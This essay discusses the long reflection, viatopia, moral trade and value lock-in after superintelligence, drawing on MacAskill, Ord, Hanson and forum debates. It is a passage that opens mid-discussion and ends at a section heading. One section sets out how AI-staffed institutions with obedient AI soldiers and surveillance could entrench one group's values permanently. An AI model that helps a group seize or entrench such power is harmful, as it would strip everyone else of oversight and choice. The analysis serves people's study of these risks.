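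The table's last column seems too optimistic for the view in the third row. In *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that on this view, one bad star system among the roughly 10²² stars within reach would keep the future from being mostly great. A group that ran cruel farms on its own planets because it liked the food would do that much damage without threatening anyone. Other groups would have to pay to end every such practice.

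MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, and should make sure that views with a low ceiling get a small share of resources, since a small share is enough to satisfy them almost completely. The second conclusion is a strong argument for dividing resources instead of putting them all into one plan, because a winner with linear values might leave nothing for anyone else.

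### Concentrated power, bans and free riders

Trade needs several parties with something to offer. If a few people hold all the power, it is less likely that any of them has the correct view. MacAskill says, in a passage quoted under *How to make the future better*, that a dictator probably won't have good values, "and then there's no one else to trade with". Dividing resources into ten billion equal shares would avoid this problem at first, but it would return if a few buyers later acquired most of the shares.

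Spreading power widely also has a danger, since a majority may ban things that a minority values highly and the majority doesn't care about. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could argue that these are bans on the best goods money can buy. The owner of a galaxy therefore also needs some protection against being outvoted about how to use it. Most people would still want limits on that protection, because otherwise it would also cover the cruel farms.

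Separate owners may also neglect things they all value. Suppose a thousand groups have one planet each. A planet spent on its owner's private project is worth 1 to the owner, while a planet spent on a common project is worth 0.01 to every group. If all contribute, each gets 10. A group that holds back while the others contribute gets 10.99, so every group is tempted to hold back, and if they all do, each gets only 1. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* concludes that people are most likely to fund such projects where power is broadly distributed but a government can tax everyone for purposes they vote for. It also raises the possibility of funding them voluntarily. Without a way to do that, groups that divide the universe would still need some common authority to fund these projects.

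### Who gets a share

Dividing resources equally among people is a moral choice, even though it looks neutral. Somebody who thinks resources should go to those who need them most, or who would use them best, has no reason to accept it. An equal division also requires a date for counting the population, and a country that doubles its population before then would double its holdings.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a similar problem in *No Easy Eutopia*. If everyone alive received an equal share and trade were limited, much of the universe would go to people who had no use for it, wasted it or did harm with it. Some environmentalists would regard any widespread settlement as a catastrophe and want most of the cosmos left as a nature reserve. Others would think a reserve would waste almost everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that every possible allocation is likely to look catastrophic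 from some moral view.

They don't favour equal shares over other rules. They warn that letting whoever arrives first keep what they find might leave a tiny number of owners with nearly everything. Freer trade would reduce the waste under equal shares, since people with no use for a galaxy could sell it.

MacAskill's more general answer to not knowing the right rule is to make early rules, such as those on the use of space resources, explicitly temporary. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill acknowledges that people may spend huge sums competing for influence each time a rule comes up for renewal.

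They also rule out some useful bargains. Moorhouse, writing as finm (2026), argues in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that certain deals are possible only while people are still uncertain. A homeowner can insure against lightning before it strikes but not afterwards. Similarly, two countries that don't know which of them will lead in AI could both gain by agreeing now to share the results. Once one has pulled ahead, it has no reason to sign. But such a deal is worthless if the winner can cancel it, so it has to bind people who haven't finished reflecting. In this respect, early division conflicts with the long reflection's original purpose of putting off permanent decisions.

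Jefferson's principle also raises the question of people who don't exist yet. Under the 2018 proposal, each person alive when resources are divided gets a share, and everyone born later depends on inheritance, gifts or trade. Animals get nothing, and neither do digital minds unless people decide to count them. Enslaved people could resist, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that moral progress may not reach victims who can't. People might design digital minds that never complain about their servitude.

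They reply that the excluded can benefit if some shareholders care about them. If most people care little about digital minds, and treating them well costs little, a minority that cares a great deal can pay the rest to do it. This works best for cheap improvements, and it makes the treatment of the excluded depend on how many people care and how rich they are. It also exposes those people to extortion. In the essay's example, Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals in order to extort resources from Bob, who cares about them.

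### If most plans miss a narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great. People might avoid every obvious disaster and still get something important wrong, such as how to treat digital minds or how many people there should be. As a simple illustration, suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A civilisation that did very well on four factors but scored 0.03 on the fifth would achieve less than 3% of the possible value.

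If that is right, most groups that planned separately would fail. This is a stronger form of MacAskill's 2018 worry, but it applies equally to a single plan for everyone. Suppose value is linear and only one of a thousand possible plans has any value. If humanity picks one plan at random and follows it everywhere, it has a one in a thousand chance of achieving everything. If a thousand groups with equal shares each try a different plan, humanity is certain to achieve a thousandth of the possible value. The expected value is the same. If value has an upper limit, however, dividing resources could do far better, since a thousandth of the universe might be enough to come close to that limit.

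Even if value is linear in resources, trade could raise altruists' share above a thousandth. Many owners would have limited wants and would sell most of what they held, so people with unlimited wants would end up with nearly all resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in N of the people with unlimited wants. With one altruist in a thousand, altruists might control about 1% of resources. For people with the correct view to control half, about one person in twenty would have to be an altruist, even if every altruist held that view.

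The paper accepts that this leaves a mostly great future far from assured. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

A single plan would have the advantage if people were much better at finding the right one by reflecting together. But people who own resources separately can still argue with each other, and groups that try different ways of living may learn from the results. A reader commenting on *How to make the future better*, though, expected philosophical progress to go off course more easily in a decentralised and competitive world. Neither side has much evidence, because no society has reflected on such questions in either way.

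MacAskill still hopes that people will converge. He and Moorhouse recommend acting mostly on the assumption that, in good conditions, a fairly large fraction of people would reach the same view, as would many aliens and AI systems. Their main reason is that individual efforts to improve the future would achieve more if this is true. That may be a sensible way to choose a career, but it doesn't make convergence more likely, and people deciding how to divide the universe would also have to plan for the possibility that it never happens.

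## An intermediate society with no fixed destination or end date

People need some arrangement to live under in the meantime, whether or not they ever converge on the same values. MacAskill calls a good one viatopia, which he glosses as "by way of this place". *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill 2026) defines it as a halfway stage from which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He now describes the long reflection as one of several proposals for viatopia. Others include Nozick's framework of voluntary communities, MacAskill's own morally exploratory world, and Archipelago, a similar scheme by the blogger Scott Alexander.

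The idea is that people can often recognise a good intermediate stage without knowing where they will end up. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

### What the concept keeps and what it drops

In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60% chance of reaching such an outcome and a 40% chance of extinction, which counts as zero, has an expected value of 60% of the best, so it qualifies. If the 40% chance were of a future as bad as the best one is good, the figure would fall to 20% and the society would not qualify. MacAskill estimates the expected value of the future at 5% to 10% of the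 best if humanity survives, so by this test present society falls far short of viatopia.

To describe what a viatopia would contain, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. He suggests that societies have primary goods too, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

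He adds conditions that would help a society steer itself. People should keep a wide variety of futures possible, and become more able and more willing to reflect on their values. Public deliberation should let better arguments win out over time, and decision-making should help people realise what they value as fully as possible. The arrangements should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the whole list provisional.

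Much of this comes from the long reflection, especially the low risk, the stability and the open options. But the new concept doesn't require a separate phase of history devoted to working out what is valuable. Reflection is one of several conditions, and people could meet it while doing other things. MacAskill also no longer assumes that the intermediate state must last a long time.

### How it differs from solving problems one at a time

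MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other attitudes to the future. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it. He thinks they have a bad record, because each generation's ideal has looked abhorrent to later generations. The futurist Kevin Kelly's "protopianism", which resembles what the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, abandons grand aims. Its followers fix the most urgent problems one by one, like a walker who always steps uphill without asking which hill is highest.

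A forum commenter called Simon asked for cases in which protopianism and viatopianism would recommend different actions, since reformers already pursue most of the goods on MacAskill's list. MacAskill gave an example a month later in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A protopian sees people dying of disease and poverty, expects advanced AI to solve both, and wants it as soon as possible. MacAskill would accept slower relief in return for a lower risk of locking in a terrible future. The interviewer, Wiblin, pointed out that an AI that might soon kill everyone is also an urgent problem. MacAskill replied that this kind of risk is harder to evaluate and that protopianism offers no way to judge which problem matters more.

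His own list doesn't settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down either, because it includes both technological capability and low catastrophic risk, and the choice is largely between those two. Under the formal definition, people should take whichever course has the higher expected value. But to calculate that, they need some idea of what a near-best future is, and viatopia was meant to work without one.

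Popper is also closer to MacAskill than the contrast suggests. He favoured small steps partly because people can correct them, which is a reason to oppose irreversible ones. The two approaches differ most clearly when a step does no visible harm for a long time. Suppose governments agreed that whoever reaches a star system first will own it. The treaty would hurt nobody for decades, so a reformer looking for urgent problems would leave it alone. Somebody aiming for viatopia would oppose it from the start, because a few owners might eventually hold most of the galaxy permanently.

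Wiblin asked whether the notion was vacuous, and MacAskill accepted that it was a framework for organising thought and not very substantive by itself. Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill compares viatopians to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to survey the terrain. But travellers know from experience that height gives a view, whereas nobody has watched a society steer itself to a near-best future. Mathers's doubt has more force against the steering conditions, such as making sure that better arguments win, than against the primary goods, because people have plenty of experience of war, poverty and plague.

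Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention the concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill put this first among the open questions he listed in the interview. He asked how widely to distribute power, whether AIs and future generations should have some of it, whether to make major decisions early or delay them as long as possible, and whether to decide by voting, auction or some other method. Some people who worry about existential risk would prefer a single powerful actor during the dangerous years, because every additional actor is another that might release a plague or a hostile AI. MacAskill thinks this view isn't insane, but he doubts that a dictator would have good values and expects one to have little inclination to examine them.

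### Whether markets would be enough

MacAskill warns against accepting whatever emerges from markets and geopolitics. Simon replied that markets might be the best route to viatopia. In his proposal, governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating and would tax activities by the amount of harm they do to outsiders (a Pigouvian tax). He based this on the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which he took to suggest that markets without these problems maximise social welfare.

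Ord corrected him, noting that the first theorem shows only that such markets reach Pareto efficiency, where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. An outcome that is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion can be Pareto efficient. Ord allowed that, without market failures, everyone might at least be as well off as now, but billions could still be as poor as they are today.

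Suppose two people divide 100 units of wealth, and each person's welfare is the square root of her wealth. A division of 99 and 1 is efficient, since neither can gain without taking from the other, and it gives a total welfare of about 11. An equal division gives about 14, but voluntary exchange won't lead there because the richer person would lose. Ord added that, under the second welfare theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best, but only after a transfer of wealth, which may have to be enormous and often accounts for most of the improvement.

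Simon accepted that he had said too little about redistribution. His revised hypothesis was that markets, antitrust law, and redistributive taxes might together be enough, and that present political institutions might grow along with the economy. He thought this was a better starting point than designing institutions from scratch.

Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, had already asked why the present mixture of democracy and capitalism would not be good enough. He suspects that powerful AI would accelerate some parts of it much more than others. He expects the fastest-growing parts to include addictive products, organisations that mainly seek more power, and research into dangerous technologies. He thinks most or all of the system may survive, with additions such as AI advisers that help officials foresee the effects of their decisions. Simon's proposal to redesign taxes and antitrust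 rules is partly a response to the same worry about uneven growth.

Even with perfect taxes and transfers, markets serve the values buyers already have. The original case for a long reflection was that those values may be badly wrong. For centuries people bought and sold slaves in working markets. A tax on harm would have ended the trade only if the government had counted harm to enslaved people, and whether to count it was the moral question in dispute. Simon's scheme could form part of a viatopia, but people would still need a way to find out whose interests the taxes ignore.

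### Knowing how to reflect

Dai's comment on the essay addresses the two conditions that concern reflection itself, which are improving people's ability to examine their values and letting better arguments win. He objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack both the "hardware" to reflect well (raw mental capacity) and the "software" (a reasonable philosophical tradition). He therefore calls for a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone agrees on the right way to deliberate.

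If Dai is right, MacAskill's list includes the problem it was meant to help solve. A society that wants better arguments to win needs to design its schools, media and assemblies to favor them, and the designers need a standard for what makes an argument better. They can't find that standard by reflecting unless they already know how to reflect.

The problem may be less circular than this suggests. Scientists improved their methods without first agreeing on a theory of method, because they could see that some methods led to better predictions. Someone could similarly test a way of deliberating against questions that have since been clearly answered, and trust it somewhat more on questions that are still open. But this works badly for the questions that matter most to Dai, since nobody can check an answer about the best use of a galaxy. It also doesn't deal with people who don't want to reflect.

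MacAskill instead tries to get around the problem by relying less on everyone reasoning well. Of the routes to a near-best future he described to Wiblin, he finds moral trade the most promising because it needs only a minority with the right values. That weakens Dai's demand for universal agreement, but the minority must still recognise good arguments, and the majority must reason well enough to refuse extortion, which MacAskill calls his biggest worry about the approach.

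### Before superintelligence or after it

Ord told Dai that he pictured the reflection coming before superintelligence, whereas MacAskill presents viatopia as an answer to what should come after it. The formal definition of viatopia doesn't require that order. A society that had held back from superintelligence, kept its other risks low and left its options open might well be on track for a near-best future. Ord and MacAskill disagree mostly about what people can still bring about. MacAskill starts from the fact that many of the largest companies are racing to build superintelligence, and says the transition is beginning now.

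Tristan Katz, a commenter, objected to this framing. He argued that if the transition could be as momentous as the evolution of life but happen within a few years, the priority should be to delay it until people can make it safe. He compared the essay to one written just before the invention of nuclear weapons that described a good nuclear future without saying that delay would be best. Jonas Hallgren replied that the priorities change if someone will build the technology anyway, and that people find it easier to act on a positive picture than on a prohibition. Both can be right, since a government could work for a delay and also prepare for its failure, though it would have to take care that the preparations didn't make failure look acceptable.

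The order strongly affects who does the reflecting. If reflection comes first, human beings do it over many generations, with narrow tools such as theorem provers. If it comes afterwards, AI systems could do most of the reasoning, and people would judge or simply accept the results. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin (2026) reports that MacAskill expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions to such systems, whose dispositions a handful of people in a few companies now choose. Those few people could then influence the reflection more than any philosopher. Dai expects AI either to make people's reasoning worse or not to improve it enough. He has argued elsewhere on the forum that developers train AI on abundant data and quick feedback, both of which are lacking in philosophy.

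It also matters for the length. The estimates vary enormously:

| Source | Estimated length |
|---|---|
| MacAskill, January 2018 | 10,000 years |
| MacAskill, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years |
| Global Priorities Institute, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Dai, 2019 | Thousands or millions of years |
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries or more |
| MacAskill, 2025 | Months, or thousands of years if people insist on doing all the thinking |
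| Ord, 2026 | Ideally thousands of years |

Aldred reported in 2024 that people in some private discussions took seriously a reflection lasting only weeks. The long estimates are better read as the time humanity could reasonably spend on reflection than as forecasts, since MacAskill and Ord defended them mainly by showing how little such a delay would lose compared with the whole future. The short estimates depend on how much thinking AI could do. In his viatopia essay, MacAskill reasons that superintelligence would make so much thinking available that the process might not need to last very long in calendar time.

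Some invented numbers show what this assumes. A thousand philosophers working for 10,000 years would do ten million years of work. A million AI systems, each as able as one of the philosophers and ten times as fast, could do the same work in one year. But if the work were a chain of 1,000 steps, each taking a philosopher a year and depending on the step before, it would take the AI systems a century, however many there were. Some of what people hoped to learn can't be sped up at all. To find out how a city's second generation feels about growing up there, people have to wait for the children to grow up.

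People who received a complete moral theory after six months would still have to decide whether to trust it, and might need to follow the reasoning themselves first. For this reason, MacAskill allows that the reflection could take thousands of years. A short reflection would spare people now alive most of what they would lose by waiting, but they would have to defer to machines on the questions where mistakes are hardest to detect.

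### Why a reflection might never end

The longer versions face the charge of finality because a period meant to be temporary could become permanent. Hanson expects this of static societies because people would grow more attached to a static world and a small group could veto its end. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he also quotes Stocker, who wondered why people who could really carry on a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

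Vetoes can make the reflection hard to end even when each body that holds one is likely to agree. If 50 governments or other bodies must all agree to end it, and each independently agrees with probability 95%, the chance that all agree is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The table shows this chance for different numbers of required votes, including the case where growing attachment to the static world lowers each body's probability of agreeing to 80%.

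| Votes needed to end the reflection | Each agrees with probability 95% | Each agrees with probability 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 8% | 0.001% |
| 45 of 50 | 96% | 5% |
| 34 of 50 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

An 8% chance of unanimity doesn't by itself mean that the reflection would last forever. If the bodies voted every year and each vote were independent, there would be an even chance of a unanimous vote within about nine years. Deadlock becomes permanent when the same objectors refuse every time, as people with settled convictions tend to, or when attitudes shift as Hanson predicts. His two reasons therefore strengthen each other. Dropping the unanimity rule would help a lot, and a two-thirds rule would still work even after a considerable change in attitudes. But a passing enthusiasm among two-thirds of the members could then end the reflection too soon.

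MacAskill could add that, on many moral views, an endless reflection would fail his own test for a viatopia. If value grows with the resources people use well, a civilisation that debates forever and leaves the galaxies empty achieves almost none of the value it could. But that leaves open how to prevent an endless reflection.

Ord replies that people would approve technologies one at a time, so they would never have to vote on the whole reflection. This deals well with the change in attitudes, because a society that adopted something momentous every few centuries would not get used to standing still. It is a weaker answer to the problem of vetoes, because if every approval needed all 50 bodies, each proposal would have the same 8% chance of passing. With ten proposals, there would be a 55% chance that at least one passed, but most would fail, probably including the most controversial, such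 as superintelligence.

### Extending a short pause

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests beginning with a commitment so short that nobody has to settle its eventual length. His argument starts from a danger he calls lock-in escape velocity. The leaders of a world government might at first be able to secure their power for only ten years. If they use those years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure forty, and keep doubling, they will have ruled for 1,270 years after seven terms.

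MacAskill thinks people could use the same process for good. The country leading in AI might pause frontier development for one month, which it could probably do alone without losing its lead. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and later several more. They would make each decision with the latest information and better AI advice than anyone has now. Alternatively, once there is human-level AI that reliably does what people intend, the leading country might invite representatives of every nation to spend a month writing a constitution for the new era, including rules on space resources and the rights of AIs. If a month proved too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. MacAskill calls the idea radical but thinks it is more feasible than a deliberate pause of centuries.

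Whether this answers Hanson depends on what happens when a term runs out. If the pause lapses unless everyone agrees to extend it, any one party can end it. Fifty bodies that each independently favour an extension with probability 95% would have only an 8% chance of agreeing to one, so the reflection would probably end at the first vote. If the pause continues unless everyone agrees to stop, Hanson's problem remains. MacAskill doesn't specify a rule. In his first example a single government decides, which avoids vetoes but gives no one else a say.

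Even a rule that lets the pause lapse unless it is renewed may not be enough to keep it temporary. If a lapse would restart an unrestrained race to build superintelligence, delegates who disliked the temporary constitution would still vote to renew it because they feared the race more. The worse the fallback, the more likely they would be to renew. A convention could reduce this pressure by agreeing at the start on a tolerable fallback, such as keeping the strictest safety rules while other restrictions expire.

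The length of the terms also matters. Reaching 1,000 years in one-month terms would take nearly 12,000 renewals, and even if each passed with probability 99.9%, the chance of getting that far would be about six in a million. If terms started at one month and doubled each time, 13 renewals would be enough, but the last would bind people for almost 700 years, long enough for Hanson's static society to form. In a related comment on the essay, Jacob Watts wrote that conventions lasting for ever longer periods describe a world gradually sliding into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year, rather than simply a world that deliberates more.

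Watts also thought the comparison with a dictatorship was inexact. A ruler consistently wants power, and each term gives him more means of keeping it, but the members of a convention may change their minds about what they want, so there is no obvious reason for one extension to lead to the next. MacAskill answers that a little reflection may show decision-makers how much more they need. That is plausible for the early extensions, but later it becomes hard to distinguish from the process Hanson describes, since people who have grown wiser and people who have merely grown used to waiting would both vote to continue. One sign of the difference would be whether the reasons for each extension changed as earlier questions were answered. Another would be whether opponents could still campaign openly and sometimes win.

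Another commenter, OscarD, expected people who favour rapid progress to see the one-month pause as a slippery slope towards an indefinite one. MacAskill's published plan gives them reason to think so, which makes it harder to build a coalition for the short pause. OscarD didn't want advocates to hide the plan. They could instead offer a maximum total length, which would reassure opponents but remove the flexibility that makes bootstrapping attractive.

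In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested the founding of a new country as a comparison, and MacAskill discussed the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. He admired it for "locking in a method that doesn't involve lock-in itself", because its constitution left room for debate and amendment. Under the earlier Articles of Confederation, every state had to approve an amendment, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal blocked a tax that Congress badly needed. The delegates in 1787 were instructed only to revise the Articles, but they wrote a new constitution and disregarded the unanimity rule, declaring that nine of the thirteen states could bring it into force among themselves. It helped that a reluctant state could stay outside for a while, as Rhode Island did until 1790. A worldwide delay of superintelligence could not easily work if a country stayed outside.

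The delegates locked in a policy as well as a method. They barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and made that clause unamendable until then. The convention needed the votes of slaveholding states, and a convention on the future of humanity would likewise need the votes of any group able to wreck it.

Some people would drop the end point. A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed viatopia "all the way down", in which people never give more than a provisional answer to how they ought to live, even after eons. Arel describes a similar proposal by Cotton-Barratt, who imagines careful reflection at every stage instead of one process that settles everything. On these views, Hanson's question of when the reflection stops matters much less, because people act on their provisional answers as they go. But some steps, such as launching a self-sufficient fleet to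 another star, can't be undone, so each time one comes up, people must either take it while some doubt remains or put it off again.

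## The claim that the long reflection protects the critics' own pluralism

People can go on giving provisional answers only while nobody is able to impose a final one. Some defenders of the long reflection doubt that this will stay true for much longer, and they turn the doubt into an argument aimed at their liberal critics. If those critics dislike the thought of one plan for everybody, the defenders argue, they should welcome a few restraints that would stop anyone from carrying one out. The argument has four steps:

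1. Without restraint, one actor, ideology or technology will probably settle the long-term future for everyone.
2. That would end the diversity and open debate that liberal critics value.
3. A few shared restraints could prevent it.
4. Liberal critics therefore have reason to accept those restraints.

A version of this claim appears in the forum thread on Hanson's criticism. A sceptic expected humanity, if it survived, to "bumble along as it always has", and thought grand schemes to redesign it would probably fail and would be "incredibly dangerous" if they worked. A defender answered that the bumbling would not continue by default. Everyone might die, people might live at bare subsistence, or the economy might carry on with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. The defender wrote, "If we want humanity to continue bumbling on, we need to do something", and described the long reflection as a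 proposal for how to do it.

The sceptic agreed that survival was worth working for, but preferred a social movement with realistic goals that gradually won people over. Defences against plagues and nuclear war would also help people survive, so survival alone gives a pluralist no special reason to support a long reflection. The argument that the reflection protects pluralism depends on cases where people survive but can no longer live and think differently from one another.

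Someone can accept this claim without caring much about moral discovery. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) argues that the usual liberal reasons for valuing freedom extend to people in the far future, and that protecting their freedom plausibly justifies some restrictions.

### The lock-in paradox

In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which values may later become fixed far more completely unless people make a few institutions and ideas permanent. A society that fixes nothing leaves its members free to end all future choice. People who want to keep the debate open have to defeat every attempt to close it, because a single success would end it.

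Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) generalise this reasoning in *AGI and Lock-in*. A small yearly chance of entering a state that society never leaves adds up over time, just as a small yearly risk of catastrophe does, so society will almost certainly enter one eventually. They infer that all such states could become permanently very unlikely only if people had already stabilised something. A reflection lasting thousands of years would therefore need some fixed rules to remain a reflection.

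MacAskill would have people lock in rules that protect the process, such as free speech, the right to leave and the ban on conquest in his morally exploratory world, but not the moral opinions of the present. The rules should leave as many options open as possible, which also means preventing smaller lock-ins along the way. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that if the Nazis had won the war, people now would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress, and that nobody should want to lock in current Western values either. Stein, in the review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, takes the 2022 book's main lesson to be that people should not impose their own judgements on later generations who will probably have greater insight.

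MacAskill also has a fallback, which Schliesser quotes. If lock-in is going to happen anyway, he wants people to push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest an institution that only a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, could change.

Process and content are hard to separate. A permanent ban on slavery settles a moral question, yet few liberals would leave that question open, and without the ban some people could not join the debate at all. Rules about process also reflect values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have shaped the very distant future. Their constitution has helped some liberal values last for more than two centuries, and if the United States is first to superintelligence, it might build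 those values into lasting institutions. He also warns that the whole world might commit only to some minimal moral norms, and that these could "inexorably lead to more thoroughgoing lock-in over time", so a measure meant to prevent lock-in can cause it. A reviewer at AIER, a free-market institute, goes further and reads MacAskill's rejection of an entirely laissez-faire approach as a sign that he is excited by power.

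### How one group could settle the future

Most of the evidence for step 1 concerns what AI would make possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution staffed by such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

To lock in its values, an institution would first have to remember them exactly. Writing preserves some of what people thought, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. A stored digital mind could answer. Storage errors are easy to correct by keeping several copies and restoring the version most of them share. Suppose each copy of a single digit has a 1% chance of corruption per century, independently of the others, and a machine compares the copies every hundred years.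 With one copy, an error within a million years is practically certain. With nine copies, the chance is about one in 8,000. Longer records need more copies, but the number grows slowly.

The institution would also have to keep acting on those values. Unlike human officials, AI systems might be designed to have no desires that compete with their task. If learning gradually altered their goals, the institution could start up an unaltered copy whenever a difficult case arose, or have many copies vote. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

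Finally, it would have to defend itself. With overwhelming economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons, founding a rival or escaping into space.

Every past regime eventually fell or changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four causes and explain why each might no longer apply.

| What changed past regimes | Example | What might remove it |
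|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government |
| Ageing and death of rulers | Ideology shifted with new leaders in the Soviet Union and China | Much longer lives, or AI systems that never age |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A point at which people have made all the major inventions |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launched coups or refused to stop them | AI soldiers and police that always obey |

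They include an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that weakens the second row. It suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would have held power for only four more years. Most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, so longer lives would matter mainly in combination with the other changes.

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that lasting lock-in is feasible and also fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. If AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, a country with a small lead could soon have a decisive one. Its leaders would have respectable reasons to entrench themselves, since widespread surveillance might prevent attacks with engineered diseases. They would also have selfish ones, because people who expect to live indefinitely gain more from staying in power.

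Some of his mechanisms need no dictator. People will probably design most future minds and may be able to choose their children's preferences. Each generation could then pass on its morals unchanged, ending the turnover that has helped moral views improve. People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and communities might press their members to become permanently unable to reconsider a view they find repugnant. These cases are awkward for step 3 because no one in them has seized anything. To prevent them, people would have to restrict what others do to their own minds and families, which goes well beyond the few shared restraints a liberal critic would expect.

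### How strong the evidence is

MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in how good the future might be to disappear this century, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is his own judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will occur. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most cautious about keeping AI systems faithful to their values over long periods. They think there is at least a 20% chance that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that this is more likely than not if the society doesn't meet aliens. But they allow that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. They also say that if careful thinkers all tend towards similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions could preserve arbitrary values. Holden Karnofsky,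 who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case, and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*.

Hanson denies step 1, at least for the near future. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values still change a great deal. Software is immortal too, but it changes and decays. He thinks one power could take over the world and hold its values fixed only if a single AI system made a sudden leap, and he doubts that this will happen. This doubt matters more than his comparison with cities, which has limited force because no one designed a city to keep its values by consulting unaltered copies of its founders.

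Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that the argument assumes most of the world's powers will agree to create an institution and arm it against everyone else. The danger would then arise only from something close to world peace, which he considers utopian to expect of great powers under the stress of climate change. That is a fair criticism of one route to lock-in, but it doesn't apply to the other, in which a single country pulls ahead. Schliesser also observes that by MacAskill's account, long-lasting values have mostly come from conquest, and concludes that people who want diversity should study the institutions that prevent empires. He adds that technology needn't make values uniform, since writing greatly increased the variety of ideas.

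Step 2 also has a gap. MacAskill considers a future in which star systems are so easy to defend that nobody can conquer them. Whoever held them first could keep them forever, which counts as lock-in. But if thousands of different societies held them, their variety might last forever too. People would lose the chance to change who rules where, and residents might lose the chance to leave. A pluralist who cares mainly about many ways of life existing side by side could accept that outcome, but one who cares about open debate could not.

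The more likely lock-in is without restraints, the more risk a critic should accept from the restraints themselves. Suppose that restraints would halve the chance of a lock-in that ends pluralism, but that whoever enforces them might impose one. If the chance without restraints is 30%, restraints cut it by 15 percentage points, so a pluralist should accept them as long as the chance that the enforcers impose a lock-in is below 15%. If the chance without restraints is 2%, the chance that the enforcers impose one has to be below 1%. Hanson thinks that lock-in by takeover is unlikely and that central powers are dangerous, and both views give him reason to reject the argument.

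### Hanson's objection from values

Hanson would also object even if lock-in were likely, because he doesn't judge the future by whether it preserves what people value now. A participant in the forum thread claimed that the world of his *Age of Em*, with its economy of copied minds, would contain very little of what we value. Hanson replied that he does have values, and that such an age would probably contain more of what he values than the present does.

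Another participant tried to rank his preferences, putting first the versions of that age in which people imposed constraints, with or without a century of reflection beforehand. Hanson had already said that he preferred the unconstrained age to an eternal reflection, and he replied that he did not have "great confidence" in such constraints.

He doubts that restraints would do any good, and he rejects the assumption in step 2 that critics should care most about avoiding the loss of present diversity. He thinks values have always changed under competition. In his review, he suspects that many people who want to regulate competition believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

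Hanson credits MacAskill with less certainty on this point, which narrows the dispute. MacAskill doesn't want to preserve present values either, but they disagree about which process should choose the replacements. MacAskill trusts argument and comparison more than success in producing weapons or children, while Hanson doubts that argument has ever changed values much. Hanson also accepts that competition may eventually make one set of values dominant, though much more slowly than regulators would. So someone who wants diversity for its own sake can't fully rely on him, although he is a useful ally against a central authority.

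His preference is also a weaker objection to a limited reflection than to an eternal one. It becomes relevant if a limited reflection could become permanent, which he considers a real possibility where a small group can veto ending it.

### Creeds that call for acting now

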